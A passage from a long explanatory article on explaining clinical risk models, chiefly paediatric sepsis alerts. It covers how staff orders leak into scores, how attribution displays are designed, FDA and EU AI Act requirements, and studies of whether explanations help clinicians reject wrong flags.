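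Agniel and colleagues deliberately used simple models with one type of test each, so they did not show that timing would outweigh results in a model with thousands of features. Whether the patient was already in hospital explained some of the effect of the hour of testing, and some test results also vary naturally over the day. Still, ordering a test is itself informative. After adjustment, the odds of dying were 1.45 times as high for patients who had a white cell count ordered as for those who did not, which adds 0.37 to the log-odds before the result is taken into account.

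Counts of tests and drugs can carry the same kind of information. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues compared the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services in *Hidden in plain sight* (2014). Patients with life-threatening disease (class 4 on a standard scale of health before surgery) had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthiest patients, and drug orders on nearly seven times as many. A feature such as "number of laboratory results" can therefore raise a score even though it doesn't record any symptom.

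A model can predict fairly well from staff decisions without using test results or vital signs. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) used data from 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals, not restricted to children. Their model used only demographic and admission details and the items billed on the first day, such as tests and drugs. Its AUROC for death in hospital was 0.89, against 0.95 for a published model that used full records. The gap was also modest for long stays (0.82 against 0.86) and for readmission (0.71 against 0.77).

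The two models covered different hospitals and patients, so the comparison is rough. Similar accuracy also does not prove that the full-record model relied on orders, because orders and measurements contain much of the same information. Totalling the attributions for orders and measurements separately would test this more directly.

### When an alert repeats the doctor's own suspicion

Hanna's doctor ordered the blood culture because Hanna looked unwell. Suppose the doctor examined her and put the chance of sepsis at 2% before the alert appeared. In the earlier illustration, a flag multiplied the odds of sepsis by 16. If the doctor applies that factor to her own estimate, she gets 25%.

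This calculation is valid only if the flag adds evidence that she has not already used. Suppose that rerunning the model without the culture order lowers the log-odds by 1.0. The score drops from 4% to 1.5%, which is below the hospital's 2% threshold, so there would have been no flag without her order. The heart rate is not new to her either. She has counted her own suspicion twice, and her estimate should have stayed close to 2%.

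An attribution helps here if it has a line such as "blood culture ordered, +1.0", because the doctor can see the overlap and discount it. If the credit is spread over dozens of order markers, counts and time intervals, she will see the overlap only if the display adds up their contributions in a separate category.

The order can keep misleading people after the result is back. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a clinician who suspects a serious condition, orders a test and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model may still rate the patient as high-risk because the clinician ordered the test. A clinician who trusts the score may then investigate further, and the new orders could raise the score again.

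The Epic sepsis model, used in many American hospitals, shows how much of a model's apparent accuracy can come from predictions it makes after staff have acted. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested it on 77,582 adult hospital stays in Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They took the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that staff had recognised the problem. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, staff placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria.

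| Predictions included | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the sepsis model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion" (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions*, 2024). The model is a logistic regression with antibiotics among its inputs, so an exact attribution would be easy to compute. The attribution could correctly show that antibiotics contributed to the score, but the warning would come no earlier.

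Staff behaviour does not account for the whole drop. There is less data early in a stay, and a simple comparison model that used no orders also got worse, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model fell further over the same interval, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it depended more on what staff had done. An Epic spokesperson replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, that organisations with different workflows had published evidence of benefits to patients.

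The outcome developers choose to predict can add to the problem. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a definition of sepsis in adults that many developers use as the outcome. A model trained to predict that moment may have hours of doctors' orders to learn from.

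Gomes, Dhanoa and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting sepsis treatment decisions in the paediatric emergency department using machine learning*, used a staff decision as the outcome. Their triage model predicts which children under 16 at a London emergency department will receive intravenous antibiotics. They chose this outcome because sepsis has no definitive test and staff have to decide whether to treat.

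The triage category accounted for 27% of the total feature importance, measured by how much each feature improved the model during training. Ten numbers that software extracted from the triage notes accounted for another 41%, and vital signs and capillary refill together accounted for 25%. The notes describe symptoms as well as opinions, so not all of the 41% reflects the nurse's judgement. Even so, a flag from this model largely means that the nurse's rating and notes resemble those of children whom doctors at that hospital went on to treat.

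An alert that repeats a colleague's suspicion can still be useful, because a doctor who has just come on shift may not know that anyone was worried about Hanna. The alert is least reliable for a child nobody has worried about yet, because the absence of orders may lower that child's score. Yet a warning would add the most for that child.

### One attribution, three children

Three hypothetical children have records identical to Hanna's. One has sepsis. Another has influenza and was screaming when the nurse took her pulse. The third has a pulse of 118, which somebody entered as 158. All three get a score of 4%, and the attribution correctly assigns +1.0 to heart rate each time.

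Staff can still tell the three children apart. A doctor who examines the first child may find mottled skin or slow capillary refill. Measuring the second child's pulse again once she is calm will show that it has come down, and comparing the third child's chart with the monitor will reveal the typing error.

A finding should change the estimate according to how much more or less common it is in flagged children with sepsis than in flagged children without it. If slow capillary refill is five times as common in those with sepsis, finding it raises the probability from 4% to 17%. If calm, playful behaviour is a quarter as common, seeing it lowers the probability from 4% to 1%. (Both ratios are invented for illustration.) The findings have this effect only if the score does not already include them. A doctor who feels more worried after reading "heart rate 158" on the chart has learned nothing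 new, because the model already used that reading.

### Errors in the record and leaked outcomes

Attributions are most useful at the bedside when something in the record is wrong. Suppose a nurse types a 14 kg child's weight as 41 kg. The child has passed 21 ml of urine in the last hour, a healthy 1.5 ml per kilogram. The software divides by 41 and gets 0.5, which is low enough to suggest poor circulation or a kidney problem. If the attribution lists urine output first, at +0.9, and shows the volume and weight used to calculate it, the nurse will probably notice the wrong weight.

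A clinician can spot an outdated result in the same way. Hanna's blood tests are not back yet, but if somebody measured her lactate at her visit nine days ago, the software might use that as her latest value. "Lactate 4.2, +1.1" looks alarming unless the display also shows that the result is nine days old.

These two cases are hypothetical, but children's records do contain mistakes. Gomes and colleagues deleted out-of-range vital signs, which they blamed on human error at triage. They used a range check, which is simpler than an attribution and works before the model runs. The errors left for an attribution to expose are plausible but wrong values, such as 158 recorded instead of 118.

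An attribution can expose a data-entry error only if the error raises the score. If somebody enters 118 for a child whose pulse is 158, the score may stay below the alert threshold, in which case nobody will look at the attribution.

Developers can also use feature rankings to look for leakage, in which an input reveals the outcome because staff recorded it after the event or as a result of it. Yan and colleagues report that developers at SickKids check permutation importance for features that should not be available at the time of prediction, remove suspected leaked features to see how much performance changes, and run a silent trial. A single leaked feature is often easy to spot because it predicts the outcome so well that it receives a large share of the total importance.

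The SickKids team found one such problem while exploring the data for a project to predict which heart patients in the hospital would die or receive a transplant. Every transplant recipient had first joined a waiting list, so staff would already know who was waiting for a transplant. The team changed the outcome to death or joining the list. A feature ranking might have put waiting-list status at the top, but someone who knew how transplants work would still have had to recognise why that mattered.

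Other leaks do not show up in a list of features. A vital sign often has two times, when the nurse measured it and when it entered the record. If developers build the training data using the measurement time, the model learns from readings that would not have reached it yet in practice. The attribution would list "heart rate" as usual. A silent trial can expose the problem, because live readings reach the model only after someone has entered them. Kamran and colleagues also revealed the Epic model's weakness without using an attribution, by comparing predictions made before and after staff acted.

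### What a clinician can conclude

The sentences in the middle column follow from a faithful attribution or are sensible responses to it. Those in the right column would need other evidence. The lines come from several patients.

| On the screen | A clinician may say | A clinician may not say |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate 158, +1.0 | "Compared with the average child here, her recorded heart rate raised the score." | "Her heart rate is what is making her ill." |
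| Temperature 39.3 °C, +0.3 | "The recorded fever raised the score." | "If we bring the fever down, she will be safe." |
| Blood culture ordered, +1.0 | "Part of this score comes from our own decision to test her." | "The model has independently confirmed our suspicion." |
| Norepinephrine, +0.8 | "The score is higher because he is on this drug." | "The drug is putting him at risk." |
| Urine output 0.5 ml/kg/h, +0.9 | "Let's check the weight and the volume behind this figure." | "Her kidneys are failing." |
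| White cell count normal, −0.3 | "This result lowered the score." | "This result rules out sepsis." |
| Five lines that make up 90% of the credit | "We know what produced most of this score." | "The reasons are clear, so the flag is probably right." |

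## Choosing what clinicians see beside the alert

A panel beside an alert has room for a few lines, so its designer has to leave out most of Hanna's attribution. Suppose the attribution is faithful but non-localising. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the model adds up its features' contributions. The alert threshold is 2%. The contributions that raise her score add up to +3.75 and those that lower it to −1.25, which gives a net of 2.50 units and a total of 5.00 ignoring sign. The five largest of the 3,000 features contribute 0.14, 0.11, 0.09, 0.08 and 0.08, or 0.50 together, which is 10% of the 5.00.

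### Five versions of one alert

The last display in the table is a counterfactual statement, which describes what would have to be different for the model's output to change.

| Display | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| Score alone | Sepsis risk 4%. Alert threshold 2%. |
| Top-five list | Premature birth +0.14; emergency visit nine days ago +0.11; highest temperature +0.09; blood culture ordered +0.08; latest respiratory rate +0.08 |
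| Grouped bars with remainder | Heart rate +0.60; tests and checks by staff +0.55; medical history +0.35; breathing +0.25; temperature +0.15; everything else +0.60 (+1.40 and −0.80, from 1,600 features) |
| Trend since last review | Risk 2.7%, down from 4% an hour ago. Heart rate −0.30; temperature −0.15; everything else +0.05 |
| Counterfactual statement | With an average heart rate and temperature, the risk would be 1.9%, below the alert threshold. |

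If the screen shows only the score, the doctor cannot see that 0.55 units come from what she and her colleagues did, so she cannot discount them. But it also does not show her a reason that accounts for almost none of the score.

The top-five list does offer such a reason, but it leaves out the heart rate, the measurement that moved the score most, because 20 features share its credit and none of them reaches 0.08. Clinicians can't tell from the five lines alone whether they cover 10% of the credit or 90%, so the list should show its coverage: "These five features account for 10% of the credit. Another 2,995 share the rest." The same five lines would appear to cover 20% if measured against the net 2.50 units.

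Grouped bars return heart rate to the display and show how much staff activity contributed to the score. But the bar for everything else, though only as long as the heart rate bar, hides far more because it nets +1.40 against −0.80. Together, those amounts make up 2.20 of the 5.00 units of credit, or 44%. The bars for staff activity and medical history are also hard to use if they combine hundreds of tiny contributions. The nurse can recheck heart rate, breathing and temperature in a couple of minutes, and these account for 1.00 of the net 2.50 units.

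The trend would be blank for Hanna's first alert, so the table shows the version from an hour later. It explains the drop of 0.40 units but not the remaining 2.10, and a downward arrow may reassure people about a child who is still above the threshold.

The counterfactual statement is short even though the credit is widely spread, because the score needs to fall by only 0.71 units to reach 2%. Heart rate and temperature together contribute 0.75, so the software needs to name only those two. The statement leaves out the other 1.75 units, and a reader may not realise that 1.9% is still more than five times the usual risk. The statement's length also depends on the threshold, and at 1% the software would have to name at least three groups, though the attribution would be the same. There are usually several ways to get below the threshold. Removing the contributions of staff activity and breathing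 would also cancel the flag, but saying so would suggest that Hanna would be safer with fewer tests.

For this alert, grouped bars lose the least information, as long as the last bar shows its positive and negative parts separately. A top-five list with its coverage printed underneath is not misleading, but the nurse mainly learns from it that she should not rely on the list.

### Displays in use

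A hospital network in Connecticut combines several of these formats. *Patient Outcome Predictions Improve Operations at a Large Hospital Network* (Na, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues, 2023) describes software that predicts death, intensive care and discharge for inpatients at seven hospitals, with predictions updated every morning. More than 200 doctors, nurses and case managers use it. The main screen has a row for each day of a patient's stay, with the scores, some of the changes since the day before and coloured alerts. The explanation appears only when a user clicks on a score. It is a waterfall plot that starts at the average prediction for all patients and adds contributions until it reaches the patient's own score.

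In the paper's example, a patient's predicted risk of death rose from 1.9% to 23.8% overnight and set off a red alert. The waterfall plot starts at the average risk of 7%. The largest contributions come from the patient's age (6 percentage points) and a high score on a fall-risk assessment (5 points), with smaller ones from agitation and several consultation orders in the past day. The patient's age was essentially the same the day before, so the plot explains why the risk is above average but not why it jumped.

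The average stay fell by 0.67 days after the hospitals adopted the software. Users received the scores, alerts and plots together, so nobody can say whether the plots contributed. The network's tool was not designed for children.

In paediatrics, the grouped displays from Zhejiang and Pittsburgh were research prototypes, and clinicians did not see the SHAP values in the silent trial at the Philadelphia intensive care unit. The commercial sepsis model runs live, so clinicians have to understand anything shown beside its alert in the moments before the huddle, which is much harder than understanding a plot they open during a morning review.

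### What clinicians understand and prefer

Clinicians can learn to read SHAP values with very few mistakes. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) tested 15 nurses and 15 providers (the American term for doctors and others who direct treatment) on a sepsis diagnostic authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Each participant completed eight assessments using the diagnostic's interface, which showed real patients' data, sometimes with SHAP values and sometimes without.

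Participants interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments (98%). The confidence interval of 95% to 99% matches what 240 independent answers would give, but these answers came from 30 people, so it is probably a little too narrow. In all 240 assessments, participants reported that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result, and all 30 preferred the interface that included the values.

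These are strong results for comprehension and preference, but Watson and colleagues did not measure decisions.

Clinicians' preferences vary more when they can choose between explanations. For *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues recruited five emergency doctors and five infectious disease specialists at a hospital in Pavia. The models used 23 inputs, such as age, blood tests, chest X-ray findings and earlier illnesses, to predict whether patients with COVID-19 needed to stay in hospital. Each doctor reviewed ten cases and saw three explanations for each: SHAP values; a small decision tree that imitates the model for cases similar to the patient's; and a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the inputs and the outcome depend on each other.

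SHAP was the favourite overall. The infectious disease specialists chose it in 72% of their assessments, but the emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. Two doctors thought aloud while working. One, an emergency doctor, liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. Each of the two spent about 17 seconds on a SHAP explanation and over 30 on a tree.

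Half of the models' predictions were wrong, judged by what doctors had decided during the pandemic, but participants still agreed with 86% of predictions on average. They therefore accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones, even if they agreed with every correct one. Some of these were probably borderline cases, and the study had no comparison without explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations caused the agreement. It does show that doctors can like an explanation and find it clear while accepting a wrong prediction.

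*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of explanation formats. The researchers surveyed 39 nurses and doctors at two American academic health systems about a neural network that predicts death or transfer to intensive care among adults on hospital wards. For each of five synthetic patients, all with high predicted risks, participants ranked the five features they considered most important. They then saw three explanations in random order and could revise their ranking after each one.

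The attribution came from integrated gradients. The counterfactual showed three to five features whose replacement would bring the risk below the threshold. The rule listed conditions, such as a heart rate above 92 and a respiratory rate above 20, that would almost certainly keep the patient above the threshold whatever the other values were. The table's first three rows show average ratings from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), and the last row shows the average number of changes to the ranking.

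| | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features moved in the ranking | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attribution came first on every measure, but by small margins. In a final questionnaire, its advantages in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant. The comparison also favoured attribution, because the attribution display showed its own five leading features plus any others that appeared in the counterfactual or the rule. Eighteen of the 39 participants wanted to see several types of explanation together.

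A change in the ranking shows that an explanation influenced someone, but not that it improved their judgement. An expert had checked that all five patients looked high-risk, so participants had no obviously wrong flag to reject. Testing whether explanations help people reject such flags would require a different kind of experiment.

Thirty of the 39 participants wanted to see only the few most important features. That is reasonable, but a short list is misleading when the attribution is non-localising. Brown and colleagues displayed five to seven of 55 features and expressed each contribution as a number of standard deviations above the average contribution. This scale does not show how much of the total credit the displayed features hold. In the earlier 4,000-feature example, each of the ten largest features would score about 20, which looks overwhelming, but the ten together hold only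 20% of the credit.

Neither the Pavia models nor the ward model had thousands of inputs. A children's hospital could test its display by showing nurses the top-five list for a child like Hanna and asking how much of the score the five lines account for. A nurse who answers "most of it" has misunderstood the display, even if she reads every line correctly.

### What the FDA asks for

American law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January, explains how the agency interprets them. The fourth condition is that the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software to make her decision.

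To meet this condition, the FDA recommends that developers state who the software is for, identify its inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should show relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected data. To avoid overloading the reader, the FDA also advises putting the information that matters most for the decision first and making further detail available. Grouped bars that expand to show their contents fit this advice well.

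However, no list of contributions could exempt Hanna's alert. The guidance's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a professional, and software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. The FDA reasons that someone making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that people are more likely to over-rely on software when they are in a hurry. According to the National Law Review, the 2026 revision moved most of the emphasis on urgency from the third condition, which concerns the kind of recommendation, to this one.

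For less urgent software, a list of contributions could meet part of the condition. In one of the guidance's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and the doctor has plenty of time to consider them. The program still fails the condition because it does not adequately disclose its inputs and gives too little detail about the data behind it and no information about the key variables that influenced its recommendations. A list would address only the last of these faults, and one that covers 10% of the credit would hardly do even that, because the reader could not tell what mainly drove the result. For software that counts as a device, the guidance does not specify what the screen has to show.

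### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act applies its main requirements to high-risk systems. A sepsis alert could qualify as high-risk as a medical device, under the product laws listed in Annex I. In an emergency department, it might also count as a triage system, a use listed in Annex III.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for both groups. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I. The rules for medical devices may change again, because the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the list in Annex I.

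Article 13 requires "sufficient transparency to enable users to interpret the system's output" and to use it appropriately, as quoted in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024). Abgrall and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't set a specific level of explainability, and that it requires documentation and information rather than explanation tools. Bergomi and colleagues describe the Act as obliging clinical AI to explain its reasoning, but they cite an article from 2021, three years before the final text. If Abgrall and colleagues' reading is right, a list of contributions is neither compulsory nor sufficient. It could help a nurse interpret a score, but she would also need to know which children the developers tested the model on and how often its flags are right. A top-five list without its coverage might make the output harder to interpret.

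Article 14 of the Act's 2024 text, on human oversight, requires systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to over-reliance, interpret the output correctly and decide to disregard it. Feature contributions can help staff interpret a score, and a line such as "blood culture ordered" can reveal one limit of a particular score. But they do not give a nurse the authority to dismiss an alert or the time to question it. If an attractive explanation makes staff more likely to accept a wrong flag, it works against the article's purpose.

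Article 86 gives rights to patients, not clinicians. If a decision based on a high-risk system listed in Annex III significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for an explanation. Hanna's family could invoke the article only if her alert counts as emergency triage, because it does not cover systems that are high-risk solely as medical devices.

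The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it appears to have applied since the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that define high-risk systems, so the right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. Abgrall and colleagues add that experts disagree about whether the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already creates a right to an explanation.

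A list of contributions would be a poor answer to a request under Article 86, which covers the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. If Hanna received antibiotics, her father would need to hear that an alert prompted a doctor to examine her again, what the doctor found and why the doctor chose to treat her. He would learn almost none of this from "Premature birth, +0.14".

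## Whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong flags

A nurse can understand the explanation shown with a child's alert, prefer it to a score alone, and still act on the same wrong flags as before. Studies of comprehension and preference alone cannot detect this. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to show clinicians some wrong flags and count how often they reject them.

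### What a fair test has to separate

A fair test includes both correct and wrong advice, and gives some clinicians an explanation with each piece of advice and others the advice alone. Researchers then score responses to correct and wrong advice separately, because an average over both can be misleading. If 80 of 100 pieces of advice are correct, an explanation that makes clinicians accept all advice more often can raise their average accuracy even though they catch fewer of the wrong flags.

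| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 56 of 80 (70%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Right decisions in total | 66 | 71 |

Accuracy rises by five points, but the clinicians catch three fewer errors. The explanations have only made them more willing to agree with the model, which raises accuracy when the model is usually right.

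Sepsis flags in children are usually wrong. In the earlier illustration, about 5 in 100 were right. If clinicians followed and rejected those flags at the rates in the table, explanations would reduce correct decisions from 51 to 37 per 100 flags. At these rates, explanations raise overall accuracy only if more than 60% of the advice is correct. A display can therefore improve accuracy in an experiment with mostly correct advice but do harm in an emergency department. Overall accuracy also counts a missed case of sepsis and an unnecessary blood test as equally bad, which is another reason to report the two rates separately.

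It also helps to record each clinician's judgement before showing them the model's advice. The study can then count how often clinicians keep a correct answer when the model disagrees, and how often they replace a wrong answer with the model's correct one. A further test is to give some participants deliberately false explanations. If these work as well as real ones, participants are responding to the presence of an explanation and not to its content.

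### Highlighted images and biased predictions

One randomised experiment, which ran from April 2022 to January 2023, came close to this design. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

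Clinicians each judged two cases without a model's predictions, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0% (95% interval 68.3% to 77.8%). They judged six more cases with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The study randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to see image-based explanations as well.

| Predictions shown | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% interval |
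|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (the table's figures differ by 2.2 because of rounding). The difference is not statistically significant (interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the explanations may have helped a little or done slight harm. Even at the top of the interval, clinicians would have been about four points less accurate than they were working without the model.

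The point estimates leave some room for a modest benefit from explanations. The share of predictions that would have to come from the biased model to cancel out the gain from the standard one is about 20% without explanations and about 33% with them. Both figures are rough because the intervals are wide. The standard model also makes mistakes, so comparing it with the biased model is not quite the same as comparing correct advice with wrong advice. The patients were evidently adults, since chronic obstructive pulmonary disease develops over decades.

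Neurosurgeons gained equally little from highlighted brain scans. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons and trainees in Canada to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour. Each participant judged whether 25 MRI scans showed the most aggressive grade or one of the two grades below it. They graded each scan first on their own, again after seeing the model's prediction, and a third time after seeing a colour map of the regions that influenced the prediction. The researchers had compared 16 ways of making such maps and chosen the most faithful.

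The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the map. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The model was right on 22 of the 25 scans, or 88%, so a surgeon who always copied it would have done about as well as the average surgeon given both the prediction and the map. Jin and colleagues found that surgeons changed their answers only when they disagreed with the model, so their decisions moved closer to the model's. The researchers thought the maps failed because they gave no explicit reasons or clinical features that could help a doctor recognise a wrong prediction.

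The surgeons also rated how well each map agreed with their own judgement, from 0 to 10. In the four examples the paper prints, two maps for correct predictions scored 7.3 and 3.1, and two for wrong predictions scored 4.1 and 6.7. A surgeon who trusted only predictions with highly rated maps would have accepted one of the two wrong predictions and rejected one of the two correct ones. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate different combinations of correctness and rating, so they don't show how common each combination is.

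The experiment was a weak test of whether the map helped surgeons catch errors, because the model was wrong on only three scans. Surgeons also saw the map last, so one who had already accepted a wrong prediction could catch the error only by changing their mind again.

### Lists of reasons for a drug dose

Lists of influential features are closer to what Hanna's nurse would see. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of such a list with 86 intensive care doctors. Each doctor prescribed intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for 16 written cases of sepsis. Depending on the case, the doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose an AI system suggested, or that suggested dose with a display of the most important features.

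Compared with what doctors prescribed for the same patients without advice, the AI's suggestion shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml per hour without an explanation and 85 ml per hour with one. The average shift in vasopressor dose was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. The explanation did not make the advice more influential. Doctors rated the explanation's usefulness at only about 2 out of 5 on average, and those who rated it more highly did not follow explained advice more closely.

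Several doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. Clinicians could make the same complaint about a non-localising attribution, since its top-ranked features may include an old visit or a slope that scores only slightly higher than the next feature.

Nobody knows the right dose for these patients, so the experiment could not measure how often doctors caught errors. The same research group later ran a simulation with invented recommendations, some of which were plainly dangerous. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctor chose doses and then saw the AI's recommendation, which was safe for four patients and unsafe for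 two. One unsafe recommendation was to steeply increase vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% if requests for a senior opinion count as catching the error. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe ones. Safe recommendations were twice as common, so about 44 of the 107 they would have stopped were safe.

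Every recommendation came with four explanations, so the simulation cannot show what doctors would have done without them. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) provides some indirect evidence from 19 of the doctors, who wore eye-tracking glasses. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all the extra looks went to the recommended dose. Each explanation drew an average of 94 looks in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a difference.

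Festor and colleagues add that the doctors looked back at the chart or monitor no more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. They had already chosen a dose, so they probably noticed the danger by comparing it with the AI's. The unsafe doses were extreme, which the researchers acknowledge may have inflated the catch rate. Subtler errors can be much harder to catch. In a test that Nagendran and colleagues cite, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

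One of the four explanations listed the five most important features. Relative to its size on the screen, it drew the least attention, 3.3 times what chance would predict, compared with 4.2 to 6.1 times for the others. The explanation that drew the most attention for its size showed the most influential past patients, but the doctors rated its usefulness at only 1.4 out of 4. Ratings and attention were unrelated for all four explanations, which is another reason not to judge a display by asking people whether it helped.

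### When the explanation itself is wrong

The content of an explanation can still affect decisions. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to set insulin doses for 40 cases drawn from hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. They worked through the cases three times, at least a week apart, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and then with the dose and an explanation.

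| | Alone | AI dose | AI dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference from the experts' dose, in units | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The improvement from the second column to the third was not statistically significant. Confidence rose at each step, so the explanation may have increased clinicians' confidence more than their accuracy. Practice may also account for some of the gain, because the clinicians had seen each case twice before they saw it with an explanation.

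For ten cases, the researchers then randomly re-paired the features and contributions in the explanations without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and in some comparisons turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians. The doses had not changed, so the clinicians must have been reading the explanations and not just feeling reassured that they were there. However, the researchers measured benefit with a score that combines accuracy and confidence, so part of the fall may be a loss of confidence, which is reasonable when an explanation makes no sense. The result is also preliminary, because the test involved only eight clinicians and ten cases.

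Three specialists reviewed early versions of the genuine explanations, and engineers then constrained the attribution to agree with medical knowledge. For example, a fall in blood glucose should not appear as a reason to raise the insulin dose. The constraints made the explanations more convincing to experts, who judged 74.3% of the items fully correct, up from 52.5%. But if the model did raise a dose because glucose had fallen, the constrained explanation would hide that mistake from the clinician who needed to see it.

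Interviews with sixteen people, mostly at a children's hospital in the Toronto area, show how clinicians respond when explanations conflict. Ten were doctors, three nurses, two respiratory therapists and one a machine learning specialist. They had to decide whether to remove the breathing tube from an invented patient, a four-month-old with trisomy 18, a serious chromosomal condition, who was on a ventilator after heart surgery. After the participants had made a plan, the interviewers told them that a model gave a 60% chance that the infant would not need the tube again within 48 hours of its removal. The interviewers then showed them seven displays about the model and its prediction.

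One display implied that trisomy 18 had little effect on this infant's risk, and another implied that it had a large effect. The infant's history of difficult intubations suggested that the second was right. Many participants did not notice the contradiction. When the interviewers pointed it out, some doubted themselves and assumed that the model must be using information they did not have. Others concluded that the model was unreliable. Experience and profession did not predict how participants reacted, although nearly everyone from cardiac intensive care found the misleading display odd.

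Participants also had trouble telling which way a feature pushed the prediction. A long bar could mean that the feature contributed to the 60% chance of success or to the 40% chance of failure, and they often used their own medical knowledge to decide which. A clinician who does this will think the model's reasoning matches their own even when the model has the direction wrong. If a sepsis model wrongly lowers a child's score because of a high lactate, and the display shows an unsigned bar for lactate, the doctor will assume that the lactate raised the score. Plus and minus signs would remove this ambiguity.

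Nearly all the participants decided to leave the tube in. They generally considered the prediction legitimate but thought the team could do more to prepare the infant first. Scoring their decisions only by whether they matched the model's more likely outcome would have counted this as disagreement. The interviews show that the same faulty explanation can make one clinician more trusting and another more sceptical. They cannot show how common any of these reactions is, because the researchers chose a small and varied group and used an invented model.

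### Written reasons and citations

Language models can present reasons as sentences instead of numbers. For Hanna, a language model might write, "Her fast heart rate, fever and recent emergency visit raise concern for sepsis." That sentence sounds equally complete whether those features account for 90% of the credit or 10%, so a written rationale can hide that an attribution is non-localising.

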